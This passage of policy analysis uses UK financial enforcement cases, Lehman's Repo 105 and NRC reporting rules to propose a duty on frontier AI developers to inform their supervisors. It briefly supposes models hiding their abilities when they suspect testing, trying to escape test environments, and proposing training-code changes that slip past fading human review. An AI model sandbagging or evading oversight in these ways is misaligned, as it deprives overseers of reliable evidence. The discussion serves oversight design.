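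Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ also failed to keep the PRA informed in 2014. On September 2, New York's Department of Financial Services told the bank it was concerned about a consultant's report on the bank's dealings with sanctioned countries, which the bank had pressed the consultant to water down. On November 18 the department announced a $315 million penalty. It also barred Akira Kamiya, the chair of the group's London securities company and a former executive of the bank, from business involving the New York institutions it regulated. The PRA learned of the matter only after the announcement, eleven weeks after the bank first heard of the department's concern. It fined the bank £17.85 million and the securities company £8.925 million (PRA 2017). The bank's fine also covered a breach of Fundamental Rule 6, which requires a firm to organize its affairs responsibly (PRA, *Final Notice*,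 2017).

There was a better excuse for silence in this case, because New York law prohibited the bank from sharing confidential supervisory information with anyone, including another regulator, without the department's consent. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2018) on Kamiya, he learned on November 6 that New York might restrict his activities. He and a colleague, Takami Onodera, discussed how they could tell the UK regulators despite the secrecy rule. American lawyers advised that the company could consult its UK advisers but should tell them as little as possible. Kamiya told the PRA nothing in the remaining twelve days, and the PRA fined him £22,700. The PRA (2018) also fined Onodera.

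The PRA held that people with conflicting duties must still deal promptly with their UK ones. That is hard to do when another regulator has threatened penalties for disclosure, although the company could have asked the New York regulator for a waiver. AI developers may end up reporting to several governments, so an AI statute with secrecy rules should say which other regulators a company may tell without asking permission.

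### Prudential's secret takeover

The case against the insurer Prudential is the best guide to what the duty means, because Prudential disputed it at length. In early 2010 its directors wanted to buy AIA, the Asian business of the American insurer AIG, for about $35.5 billion, partly funded by the largest sale of new shares to existing shareholders in UK history. At a meeting on January 31 they agreed that a leak was the main risk to the deal and that the regulator, the FSA, might be the source. Their bankers at Credit Suisse recommended approaching the FSA by February 3, but Prudential repeatedly put it off.

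On February 12 Prudential's chief executive, Tidjane Thiam, met the FSA for its annual review of the group's strategy. Officials asked detailed questions about growth in Asia and plans to raise money. According to the FSA, Thiam discussed Asia at length without mentioning AIA. By February 17 Prudential had told its largest shareholder about the AIA deal. It did not tell the FSA until the afternoon of February 27, after the press had reported a rumor that morning.

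Prudential argued that nobody could plan around a duty to speak at the "earliest opportunity", and that the law shouldn't allow a fine under such an uncertain rule. FSA guidance also set a minimum standard for takeovers, that a firm should talk to the regulator before signing a formal agreement, and Prudential said it had always meant to do that. It also argued that the deal was still unlikely in mid-February because AIG preferred to sell AIA's shares on the stock market.

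The FSA replied in its *Final Notice* (2013) that the deal's possible impact mattered as much as its likelihood. A deal this large could have shaken confidence in the financial system, so supervisors needed time to study it even if it might never happen. Prudential didn't know how much time they would need, and that wasn't its decision to make. The FSA treated its takeover guidance as an illustration of the duty. It dated the breach from February 11 at the latest, so the breach lasted just over two weeks.

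The FSA also accepted some limits on the duty. It could penalize a firm only if the firm should reasonably have realized that it had to disclose, and it could not punish conduct that its own guidance suggested was acceptable. It agreed that Prudential had not been deliberate or reckless, and that the delay had not affected markets. Prudential also claimed that the FSA had not minded when it wasn't told about an earlier offer for AIA in 2009, but the FSA answered that Prudential had told it at the time that there was no bid.

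The FSA fined the insurance company £16 million. In a separate *Final Notice* (2013), it fined the parent company £14 million under a similar principle for companies listed on the stock exchange, and it also publicly censured Thiam. Prudential had taken the insurance company's case to a tribunal but withdrew it and settled, as Prudential's *Statement re FSA enforcement action* (2013) confirmed. As a result, no judge ruled on whether the duty was too vague.

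### Jes Staley's letter

Senior managers also owe this duty personally, and they can breach it by giving a misleading answer as well as by staying silent. In August 2019 the FCA asked Barclays how it had satisfied itself that there was nothing improper in the relationship between its chief executive, Jes Staley, and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays replied in October, in a letter Staley had approved, that the two men did not have a close relationship and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank in December 2015.

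Emails from JPMorgan, Staley's previous employer, showed otherwise. He had described Epstein as one of his deepest friends and had been in touch with him days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment. Staley argued that the letter was about whether he had known of or taken part in Epstein's crimes, and that others at Barclays had written it. In *Staley v Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the FCA's decisions, found that he had acted without integrity. It upheld his ban from senior roles in finance and reduced his fine from £1.8 million to about £1.1 million.

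AI developers could easily give answers like this. A company might truthfully write that no model had tried to escape its test environment, after privately deciding that three odd episodes didn't count. The PRA requires a firm to correct information it has supplied immediately if it has reason to think the information may have been false, misleading or incomplete. An AI supervisor would need the same rule, particularly because researchers often discover later that a test was faulty.

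### A draft duty for frontier developers

An AI version could keep the basic test and add some protections that Principle 11 lacks:

1. A frontier developer must deal openly with its supervisor and must volunteer anything about its models, safeguards or internal deployment that a careful developer would realize the supervisor needs to know.
2. The duty covers things that may have happened or may happen. The developer must consider both how likely they are and how much harm they could do.
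3. The developer must report a planned change before committing itself to it. A series of small changes counts as one change if the combined effect is significant.
4. The developer must report anything else within three days after any manager or senior researcher learns of it. A phone call is enough at first.
5. One named executive decides what to report, and every employee can contact that person directly.
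6. The developer must promptly correct any report that proves wrong or incomplete.
7. The supervisor must publish examples of what to report and what to leave out, and may not penalize a developer for following them.
8. The supervisor may not use a prompt, honest report as evidence for a fine unless the developer caused the problem deliberately or recklessly.

The fourth and fifth items address the problem in the Goldman case, where the information never reached the people responsible for reporting. The seventh turns the FSA's concession to Prudential into a rule.

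Suppose a company is halfway through training a model and finds that it can break into computer systems three times as often as the team had forecast. The model has not crossed any threshold in the company's safety framework, so a list based on those thresholds would not require a report. Under the draft, the company should report the finding, because a model with that ability could do serious harm if somebody stole it or if it misbehaved. A similar jump in translation would not need a report. Surprises are common in AI training, and it will often be unclear which ones to report. The company's own reaction is useful evidence, because a company that restricts access to the model or briefs its board can hardly claim that the supervisor wouldn't be interested. Prudential had the same difficulty after it told its largest shareholder.

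Now suppose an AI system proposes changes to the code that trains the company's next model, and a researcher approves each one. The company plans to let the changes go through automatically. This is the easiest of the three cases because it is a deliberate decision about a safeguard, much like the control failures and outsourcing contracts in the FCA's guidance. The company should report the plan before carrying it out. It wouldn't need permission, but the supervisor could ask how anyone would notice a bad change. In practice the review may disappear gradually, as researchers go from reading every change to reading one in twenty and then none. The third item in the draft covers this, though the company would have to track how many of the changes its staff read.

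The hardest case is an ambiguous sign of deception. For example, in one test run out of several hundred, a model might write in its reasoning that it is probably being tested, and then do worse than usual on a dangerous task. It may be hiding its ability, or the result may be noise. Even a low probability of deception could justify a report, because the possible harm is large and every other test of the model would become less reliable. But testers deliberately provoke this kind of behavior, and a supervisor who received every odd transcript would learn little. In a sensible published example, the company would have to report the sign if it recurs when the team repeats the test, or if the company is relying on that test to decide that the model is safe. The company could log the remaining cases for examiners to read. Two careful companies could still disagree about whether to report the same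 evidence.

### Arguments over an open-ended duty

Prudential's complaint about vagueness would be stronger in AI. Financial firms have years of guidance and penalties to learn from, and large ones talk to their supervisors regularly. A new AI supervisor would have none of this history. UK regulators have responded by gradually adding detail. GRIP's *FCA updates guidance on when to make a notification* reports one such change, on compensation to customers. Since June 2026 the FCA has specified, for instance, that £10 million of likely compensation for one product is significant. An AI supervisor could likewise publish examples from real reports with the company's name removed, but it would probably need a few years to collect enough.

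A regulator may also judge a firm's silence with hindsight. In all four cases the facts came from somebody other than the firm, and in three they were already public when the regulator heard. By then their importance was obvious. Requiring fault reduces this risk, as does a record made at the time. The FSA accepted that Prudential had not been reckless partly because the company had considered its obligations, even though it got them wrong. An AI developer could keep short notes on why it decided not to report something, and the supervisor could use them to judge the decision by what the developer knew at the time. The four cases also don't show how often firms stay silent without being found out. Inside an AI company, there may be no leak or foreign regulator to reveal what was withheld, so the duty would depend heavily on examiners and whistleblowers.

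Companies might respond by reporting everything, which banks also have reason to do when filing suspicious activity reports. In *Self-reporting obligations for regulated financial services firms*, the law firm Mills & Reeve says UK firms don't want to raise alarms about matters that prove harmless but risk penalties if they say nothing. The problem should be smaller for AI, because a supervisor would deal with only a handful of developers and could tell each one which kinds of report to stop sending. This assumes the supervisor's staff understand the reports well enough to know which ones aren't useful.

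The duty can also make a company report its own wrongdoing. According to Allen & Overy's *FCA Principle 11*, the FCA believes firms must notify it of their own breaches of competition law, a position the law firm called controversial. In the US, individuals have a Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination but companies do not, so an American statute should place the duty on the company. The draft's protection for prompt reports would reduce the remaining incentive to hide things. It should not cover the underlying conduct, or a developer could escape a penalty for almost anything by confessing quickly.

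American law already contains something close to an open-ended duty. Besides specific events, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires licensees to report any information they have identified as having a significant implication for public safety. A licensee breaks this rule only if it recognized the significance and still failed to report. This is fairer to companies than Principle 11, but it gives them a reason to avoid examining whether information is significant. US courts require penal rules to give fair notice of what they prohibit. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), however, the Supreme Court allowed looser wording in business regulation, partly because companies can ask the regulator what a rule means. A duty with published examples and a fault requirement would probably survive a challenge for vagueness. The larger obstacle is that US AI developers have no license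 to which such a duty could be attached, so Congress or a state would have to create the duty separately.

The four cases are weaker evidence for an open-ended duty than they first appear. Goldman also broke a listed rule in the United States. The PRA's present rules require a firm to report an investigation by another regulator immediately, which seems to cover the Japanese bank's case. An ordinary ban on misleading the regulator would have covered Staley's letter. Only the Prudential case clearly shows the broad duty adding something. As Prudential read the listed duty to notify a change of control, the company could have waited until just before it signed. None of the cases involved a danger that nobody had thought to list.

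A list is easier to follow and to enforce, so an AI rule should name the obvious events, such as the theft of a model. The open-ended duty is worth adding because AI is changing faster than legislators can revise a list, and because a company that finds a gap in the list would otherwise have no duty to mention it. UK regulators use both. The added burden is modest if the penalties for honest misjudgments are small. But Prudential's group paid £30 million for a breach that was neither deliberate nor reckless, and a penalty like that would make most lawyers recommend reporting too much.

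No AI statute in California, New York or the European Union appears to contain such a duty. The American laws list the incidents a developer must report. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to cooperate with the authorities as necessary. This resembles the first half of Principle 11 but does not oblige companies to volunteer information. Among the proposals for supervising developers, those of Wills and Americans for Responsible Innovation come closest. However, they rely mainly on scheduled reports and on what officials ask for or find, so a developer could still withhold other information until an official asked for it.

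## Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

US officials supervised the investment bank Lehman Brothers mostly by collecting reports and asking questions. A court-appointed investigator found no evidence that Lehman withheld anything they requested. Yet in 2007 and 2008, Lehman made its debts look smaller at the end of each quarter by moving up to $50 billion of securities off its balance sheet for about a week. No regulator knew to ask about this. Lehman went bankrupt on September 15, 2008.

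### How the trade worked

Investment banks finance much of what they own through repurchase agreements, or repos. A bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon, often the next day, for the same amount plus interest. This is in effect a loan with the securities as collateral. Lenders usually wanted about $102 of safe government bonds for every $100 they lent. Banks normally recorded repos as loans, so the securities stayed on the balance sheet and the obligation to repay the cash appeared as a debt.

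In a Repo 105 trade, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for $100 in cash and recorded a sale. It took the securities off its balance sheet and added the $100 of cash, plus a $5 asset for its right to buy them back for $100. It recorded no debt, even though it had to return the money. It then used the cash to repay other debts, which reduced both its assets and its debts by $100. A few days into the next quarter, it borrowed $100 elsewhere and bought the securities back.

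In *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, the bankruptcy examiner who investigated the collapse (Valukas, 2010) illustrated the effect with a simplified balance sheet and $50 billion of trades. The version below, like his, leaves out the small extra asset. Net leverage here is total assets minus the loans Lehman had made against collateral, all divided by shareholders' equity.

| $ billion | Before | Ordinary repo, cash used to repay debts | Repo 105, cash still in hand | Repo 105, cash used to repay debts |
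|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 7.5 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| Securities | 350 | 350 | 300 | 300 |
| Loans against collateral | 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Other assets | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Total assets | 800 | 800 | 800 | 750 |
| Debts | 773 | 773 | 773 | 723 |
| Equity | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Net leverage | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.8 |

At net leverage of 16.7, a 6% fall in the value of the net assets would wipe out the equity. At 14.8, it would take a fall of nearly 7%, so the bank looks safer. But Lehman had to buy the securities back within days and bore the risk on them throughout.

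### The accounting rule and the English legal opinion

Lehman relied on SFAS 140, a US accounting standard that took effect in 2000. The standard let a company record a transfer as a sale only if the company had given up control of the assets. A company that had promised to buy its securities back was treated as keeping control only if it had received enough cash to cover substantially all of the cost of replacing them. The standard gave collateral of 98% to 102% as typical of deals in which the company kept control. Lehman reasoned that $100 in cash could not replace $105 of securities, so it had given up control. Lehman offered the extra collateral, which its lenders did not usually ask for, to get this accounting treatment.

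The securities also had to be beyond the reach of Lehman's creditors if it went bankrupt, which normally required a lawyer's opinion that the transfer was a true sale. Lehman could not get one under US law. The London firm Linklaters provided one under English law, but it did not cover US accounting and was addressed only to Lehman's London subsidiary. Lehman's American businesses therefore passed securities to the subsidiary, which made the trades with outside lenders.

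Repo 105 trades cost more than ordinary repos with the same securities and largely the same lenders. Staff told Valukas that the purpose was to shrink the balance sheet, and their emails from the time support this. In April 2008 Bart McDade, a senior executive who later became Lehman's president, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on".

### The quarter-end figures

Lehman had used Repo 105 since 2001, generally for $20 billion to $25 billion at a time. In 2007 investors and credit rating agencies started to worry about investment banks' leverage, and much of Lehman's property and loan portfolio became hard to sell without large losses. Selling these assets cheaply would have cast doubt on the values Lehman gave to the rest. Repo 105 let it report lower leverage by temporarily removing safer, more easily traded securities from its balance sheet instead.

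| End of quarter | Repo 105 trades | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman considered reopening its accounts for anything that moved net leverage by 0.1. Repo 105 moved it by 1.7 to 1.9.

The daily figures show that Lehman used these trades to lower the leverage it reported at the end of the quarter. It had $31.0 billion of them outstanding on February 22, 2008, $40.0 billion on February 28 and $49.1 billion on February 29, the last day of the quarter. Two weeks later it had $12.8 billion. The rating agency Standard & Poor's told Valukas that it tracked Lehman's leverage only at quarter-end, so it saw none of these swings.

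### Who knew about Repo 105

Investors could not have learned of the practice from Lehman's public filings, which stated that the bank treated repos as loans. Its chief financial officer, Erin Callan, promised analysts transparency about the balance sheet and told them Lehman was cutting leverage by selling assets, but she did not mention Repo 105. Lehman's board did not know about the practice either.

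Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had known about the Repo 105 accounting policy for years and was comfortable with it. Its lead partner, William Schlich, told Valukas that the firm had reviewed the policy only in theory. For the 2007 audit, the firm did not ask whether Repo 105 volume was growing, and Schlich did not think an audit required it to consider volume or timing. The auditors had a Lehman document with two Repo 105 totals, but the later one was from February 2007, before the volume surged.

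They heard a more recent figure from Matthew Lee, a senior vice president in Lehman's finance division. On May 16, 2008, Lee wrote to senior managers about possible breaches of the company's ethics code. His letter alleged that Lehman had tens of billions of dollars of balances it could not substantiate, and that it did not value its hard-to-sell assets realistically. The letter did not name Repo 105. But when Schlich and a colleague, Hillary Hansen, interviewed him on June 12, Lee told them that Lehman had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter and brought it back days later. Hansen wrote this down, but Schlich later said he didn't remember it. Lehman filed its accounts for that quarter on July 10 and did not mention the trades in them.

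The SEC, the US securities regulator, had the clearest responsibility for Lehman. Lehman had joined the SEC's voluntary supervision program for investment banks, partly because the European Union would otherwise have supervised it. After the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York both put staff inside Lehman, much like the dedicated teams at large banks. None of the officials Valukas interviewed at either agency knew about Repo 105. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw Lehman's savings bank, reported on the repos of Lehman's main trading subsidiaries without mentioning Repo 105.

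In his testimony to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, Valukas (2010) found it hard to understand why the SEC had not asked Lehman about off-balance-sheet deals. The energy company Enron had collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts off its balance sheet, so such questions were obvious ones to ask a large bank. An open-ended duty to inform, like the UK's, would have made Lehman responsible for raising the subject.

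Telling the SEC might not have changed much. Matthew Eichner, who worked on the supervision program, told Valukas that its staff gave little weight to leverage figures and would not have seen the volume of Repo 105 as a sign of serious trouble. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed at the time, said it would have been "a huge issue" at a bank the New York Fed supervised.

### The liquidity pool

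Officials knew more about another misleading number, the size of Lehman's liquidity pool. The pool was the cash and easily sold assets that Lehman said it could use to meet short-term obligations. In June 2008 Citibank, which processed some of Lehman's trades, required Lehman to keep $2 billion on deposit. Lehman could not in practice withdraw the money without disrupting its business, but it kept counting the deposit in the pool. That month Lehman also gave JPMorgan, its main clearing bank, $5 billion of collateral and counted nearly all of that in the pool too.

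The SEC learned of the Citibank deposit in June and thought that Lehman should not count it. It neither ordered Lehman to stop nor asked about similar deposits. The New York Fed found out about this deposit only in late August. It had known about the JPMorgan collateral since at least July, and by August 20 it had realized that Lehman was counting it, but it did not tell the SEC. Between them, the two agencies knew that about $7 billion of a pool of roughly $40 billion was not really available, but until late August neither knew about both the deposit and the collateral.

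On September 10 Lehman announced that it had about $41 billion in its liquidity pool. Two days later, according to an internal document, it could readily turn only $1.4 billion of the pool into cash. By then it had pledged much more to its clearing banks.

The heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC had personally negotiated a memorandum of understanding on sharing information. Valukas traced the failure to share it to their staff. The New York Fed passed on only what the SEC specifically requested, while the SEC withheld its own analyses of Lehman's liquidity because they were drafts. Some Fed officials also doubted that the SEC had the skills to supervise a bank. Divided responsibility made this worse. Bernanke (2010), then the Fed's chairman, stressed in his testimony, *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers*, that the Fed was not Lehman's supervisor. Former SEC chairman Christopher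 Cox told Valukas that his agency had legal authority only over Lehman's brokerage subsidiary, a view Valukas rejected.

Better sharing would have exposed the $7 billion sooner, but the agencies also failed to act on the information they already had. Lehman failed several liquidity stress tests in May and June 2008, and neither agency ordered it to fix the problem. The SEC had learned in October 2007 that Lehman was more than 20% over its own risk limit, which it had promised never to exceed. SEC staff only asked whether the right people inside Lehman knew about the breach. The liquidity pool had more to do with the immediate collapse than Repo 105 did, since Lehman ran out of cash. Valukas did not claim that more forceful regulators would have saved the bank.

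### What Valukas found and what the courts decided

The bankruptcy court had asked Valukas to look for "colorable" claims, meaning claims with enough evidence that a judge or jury could accept them, so his conclusions were not verdicts. He found such claims against Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, and three chief financial officers for breaching their duties to the company, and against Ernst & Young for malpractice. He criticized the auditors for, among other things, not telling the board's audit committee what Lee had said.

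The examiner took no position on whether SFAS 140 allowed Lehman to record the trades as sales, but he objected that Lehman had not disclosed them. Fuld told Congress that the report "distorted the relevant facts" and that the accounting followed standard practice, according to InvestmentNews' *Fuld*. His argument was respectable on the narrow accounting question, since the standard allowed some repos to count as sales and the auditor agreed with Lehman's reading. It is a much weaker defense of the filings, which gave readers no hint that Lehman had sold anything temporarily.

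In 2011 the federal judge Lewis Kaplan let investors pursue claims over Repo 105, reasoning that accounts can mislead even if they comply with the rule on sales. He did not decide who was right. He dismissed much of the case against Ernst & Young but kept a claim about the accounts that Lehman filed after Lee's interview. Lehman's former directors and officers settled for $90 million, which insurance covered, and banks that had sold Lehman's securities to investors paid about $426 million. These settlements covered much more than Repo 105. Ernst & Young paid investors $99 million, and in 2015 it paid another $10 million to settle a lawsuit by New York's attorney general. It admitted no wrongdoing. Prosecutors charged nobody at Lehman over Repo 105, and the SEC brought no case over it, so no trial tested the accounting.

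### Figures arranged for a reporting date

A company that reports its position on a known date can adjust it just before then. Requiring it to report a quarterly average makes this more expensive. Suppose a bank normally has $25 billion of Repo 105 trades and doubles them for the last week of a 13-week quarter. The extra trades cut its reported assets by $25 billion on the reporting date but cut the quarterly average by less than $2 billion. To cut the average by the full $25 billion, the bank would have to pay for the extra trades all quarter.

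Later evidence supports requiring banks to report averages. Munyan's *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015) found that foreign banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from a major US repo market at each quarter-end. Munyan linked this to rules that measured their leverage on that day, while US banks had to report averages. The UK has since required its largest banks to report averages. In 2019 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed that banks should also disclose leverage using daily averages for repos. The SEC proposed in 2010 that public companies disclose their average short-term borrowing, and that financial companies also disclose the maximum, but it never adopted the rule.

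Averaging would not have fully exposed Repo 105. Lehman kept roughly $19 billion to $25 billion of these trades open throughout April 2008, and because it recorded the loans as sales, an average would also have left them out of its assets. US accounting rule-makers dealt with that in 2011 by dropping the collateral test that Lehman had used.

Daily data has the same limitation. Soon after March 2008, the SEC and the New York Fed were getting daily liquidity reports from Lehman, but their usefulness depended on how Lehman defined liquidity. A better source was the daily "scorecard" that Lehman's top executives received from April 2008. It showed how much Repo 105 was taking off the balance sheet, and regulators' staff inside the company could have asked for it.

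Unexpected questions from a regulator can reveal accounting errors even when they come late. After Valukas published his report, the SEC wrote to large financial companies about their repo accounting. Bank of America replied that it had wrongly recorded up to $10.7 billion of trades as sales at some quarter-ends between 2007 and 2009, an amount it considered immaterial.

AI developers could manipulate several likely reporting measures in the same way. If a company had to report each quarter what share of AI-written code changes a person had reviewed, it could have its researchers read every change in the last week of the quarter. It could also briefly move computing power from training to safety research, or pause the AI agents that run without live monitoring. It could test a model just before a final round of training made it more capable, then report the results as if they described the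 finished model.

Averages would help with the figures for code review and computing power. They are less suitable for measuring dangerous activity, because a model could do serious damage in two unmonitored days and the quarterly average would barely change. For dangerous activity, a developer should report the maximum as well as the average. It should also keep daily logs, so that the supervisor can ask for the figures from any past date without warning. Companies probably keep much of this data already, since computing power is expensive and they need to know who is using it.

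A developer could still choose a convenient definition, for example by calling months of everyday internal use "testing" and leaving it out of its internal deployment figures. The supervisor could therefore ask for the reports the company's executives use and make the company explain any difference between those figures and the ones it filed.

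## Reporting deadlines for nuclear events and defects

Lehman knew months ahead which days it would have to report figures for. A nuclear plant has much less control over when it reports, because most of its deadlines run from an event or from the discovery of a fault. If a reactor shuts itself down unexpectedly, the licensee has four hours to phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and 60 days to explain the cause in writing. Companies that make safety parts for the plant also have deadlines, even for faults that have harmed nobody.

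### The deadlines

The requirement to phone the NRC followed the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began at about 4 a.m., but plant staff did not call the NRC's regional office until after 7, and then they reached an answering service. The commission made immediate reporting compulsory the next year. In *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*, it told licensees to use a dedicated phone line to its operations center, where a duty officer is available 24 hours a day.

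The present rules are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR):

| Report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who must act | What it contains | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency notice (50.72) | The plant declares an emergency | One hour | Licensee | The class of emergency and the state of the plant | Phone updates, and a data feed in more serious emergencies |
| One-hour notice (50.72) | Staff depart from the plant's technical limits to protect the public | One hour | Licensee | What staff know so far | Phone updates and a licensee event report |
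| Four-hour notice (50.72) | Among others, an unplanned reactor shutdown | Four hours | Licensee | What staff know so far | Phone updates and usually a licensee event report |
| Eight-hour notice (50.72) | Among others, a fault that could have disabled a safety function | Eight hours | Licensee | What staff know so far | Phone updates and usually a licensee event report |
| Significant safety information (50.9) | The licensee recognizes that the information is significant | Two working days | Licensee | The information | The NRC's regional office decides what to do |
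| Licensee event report (50.73) | Discovery of a listed event | 60 days | Licensee | Sequence, causes, safety consequences, planned fixes | The NRC may ask for more |
| Defect evaluation (Part 21) | The company completes the document that first identifies a fault | 60 days | Supplier or licensee | A judgment on whether the fault could create a substantial safety hazard | Notice to an officer if it could; an interim report to the NRC if the work is unfinished |
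| Notice to a director or responsible officer (Part 21) | The evaluation ends and finds a defect | Five working days | The company's staff | The finding | The officer must notify the NRC |
| Initial defect notice (Part 21) | The officer receives the finding | Two days | The officer or a delegate | A short notice, preferably by fax | A written report |
| Written defect report (Part 21) | The officer receives the finding | 30 days | The officer or a delegate | The defect, the hazard, where the parts are, and the fix | The NRC may ask for more or warn other plants |

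The one-hour notice to the NRC for departing from technical limits is rare. In an emergency, operators may break a license condition without asking the NRC first if the public needs immediate protection and they can see no adequate way to provide it within the rules.

The four-hour list includes any safety or environmental matter for which the plant plans a news release or notifies another government agency. The NRC is therefore less likely to first hear of a problem from a journalist, which is roughly how the UK regulator learned about Goldman's Wells notice.

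Many equipment failures are not on the lists. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a broken pump need not count as a threat to a safety function if a working backup was available. But backups offer little protection if they all fail for the same reason, so the 60-day rule separately covers a single cause that disables equipment in several safety systems, or two backups in the same system.

### Why the phone call comes before the analysis

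In the first hour, the NRC must decide whether to start its own emergency response, which it can do without knowing the cause of the event, such as why a valve stuck. If conditions get worse during the event, licensees must call again, and the NRC can ask them to keep the line open. They must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". This requirement is useful because people who don't understand a problem tend to wait until they do before reporting it.

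eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, the government's online text of the rule, requires the written report to be clear enough for engineers who know nuclear plants in general, but not the plant involved, to follow the whole event. The licensee must describe how it found each failure, the cause if known, any human error, and earlier similar events at the plant. It must also give the manufacturer and model number of each failed component, so that other plants can check whether they have the same part.

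The NRC learns of an emergency from the call, up to two months before it would receive the written report. It still needs the written report because the call often gives only first guesses about causes. Inspectors can also compare the two accounts, which makes it a little harder for a company to change its account to look better.

An event at the Byron plant in Illinois shows how much the second report can add. On January 30, 2012, a porcelain insulator broke in the yard where outside power enters the plant, and one of the three conductors supplying Unit 2 came loose. The reactor shut down automatically from full power. The event was fairly ordinary up to this point, but the plant's electrical protection did not detect the broken supply, so safety equipment stayed connected to it and some tripped. After about eight minutes the operators worked out what was wrong and disconnected the supply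 by hand. Emergency diesel generators then started and restored power.

The licensee, Exelon, declared an "unusual event", the lowest of the four emergency classes, and so had to call the NRC within an hour. In that call it could report the shutdown, the loss of outside power and the running diesels. The written report, due at the end of March, covered the insulator and the more important problem, a protection system that could not detect the loss of one conductor out of three. The NRC alerted other plants with an information notice in March. In July its Bulletin 2012-01 required licensees across the country to explain how their own plants would detect this fault. Many plants could not detect it, and the industry began adding equipment to do so.

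In 2007, before the event at Byron, the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania found and reported that one conductor of an outside power line had been broken for weeks without anyone noticing. The NRC did not ask every plant about this weakness until after Byron. A reporting system can therefore work as designed and still miss a pattern, unless somebody is responsible for checking other sites for the same weakness.

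### Defects that have harmed nobody

Part 21 implements a 1974 law that made company directors and officers responsible for reporting dangerous defects. It also applies to companies that the NRC doesn't license, and it requires a report even if the defect hasn't caused an accident.

Suppose a manufacturer sells relays that start emergency diesel generators, and finds that it made one batch from the wrong plastic. No relay has failed. Under eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, the wrong plastic is a "deviation", a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract. It is also a "defect" if an evaluation shows that it could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of the public. The relays are a "basic component" because the plant depends on them for safety. The term also covers related services, including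 design, testing and consulting, so an engineering firm that makes a mistake in a safety calculation may have to report it.

The manufacturer has 60 days to evaluate the plastic. If it can't, perhaps because it doesn't know how each plant uses its relays, it has five working days to inform its customers so that they can do the evaluation. If it can evaluate the fault but needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report that gives a completion date. If the manufacturer finds a defect and uses all the time allowed at every step, the NRC first hears about it roughly 69 days after discovery and gets the written report after about 97. The rule sets no final deadline for an evaluation covered by an interim report.

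The rule's definition of discovery is a weak point. The 60 days begin when the company completes the document that first identifies the fault, so they do not begin if an engineer notices the wrong plastic but writes nothing down. The rule requires companies to evaluate faults as soon as practicable, but a company could delay the paperwork without missing a fixed deadline. Banks' 36-hour rule for computer incidents has a similar problem.

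Part 21 reaches suppliers mainly through their contracts. Each purchase document for a basic component must state that Part 21 applies. Suppliers must display the rules where staff can see them, keep a list of buyers for ten years after delivery, and let the NRC inspect their records and premises. The list shows who needs to be warned if a batch is defective.

A company that sells ordinary commercial parts is exempt, since it may not know that a reactor uses them. Before a plant uses such a part for safety, an organization has to check it and accept it for that purpose, a process the rule calls dedication. That organization then has to report any defects. A plant operator that has already reported a defect under the event rules doesn't have to report it again.

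The law gives an individual director or responsible officer the final duty to notify the NRC, even if somebody else sends the notice. The NRC can fine a director or officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify it, unless its separate rules on deliberate misconduct already cover that person. The maximum fine is more than $300,000 per violation for each day it continues, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for willful violations. Part 21 also makes it harder for executives to avoid learning about defects, because it requires the company to have procedures that bring each defect to an officer within five working days. Goldman had no such procedure for its Wells notice.

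### The duty to be accurate

Section 50.9 requires the information a licensee gives the NRC, and the records the rules require it to keep, to be complete and accurate in all material respects. The operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio violated this rule with its statements about the reactor's condition. A licensee can also violate it with true statements that omit material information.

The section also contains the NRC's nearest equivalent to the UK's open-ended duty to inform. The NRC's version applies only to information that the licensee has itself identified as significant for public safety or national security. The licensee then has two working days to tell the NRC's regional office, unless another rule already requires the report. To prove a violation, the NRC would need evidence such as an email in which staff called a problem serious and then decided not to report it.

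### What is public and what plants share privately

Most of these reports become public, and the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* also list correspondence with licensees and vendors among the records the agency releases.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret must ask the NRC under section 2.390 to withhold it. The company marks the confidential passages, explains in a sworn statement why it keeps them secret and how disclosure would hurt it, and normally supplies a second version that the NRC can publish. The NRC decides whether to grant the request, and it can release even a genuine trade secret if the public's need to understand a decision outweighs the harm to the company. Section 2.390 also protects details of how a plant guards itself and its nuclear material, and stricter rules cover the most sensitive security plans.

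Plants share more with each other than the NRC requires. US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, evaluate and grade each plant about every two years. The industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO also runs a database of operating experience. It keeps the grades and most of its reports from the public. It has given the NRC some reports on condition that the agency not release them, and a federal appeals court upheld this arrangement in the Critical Mass litigation.

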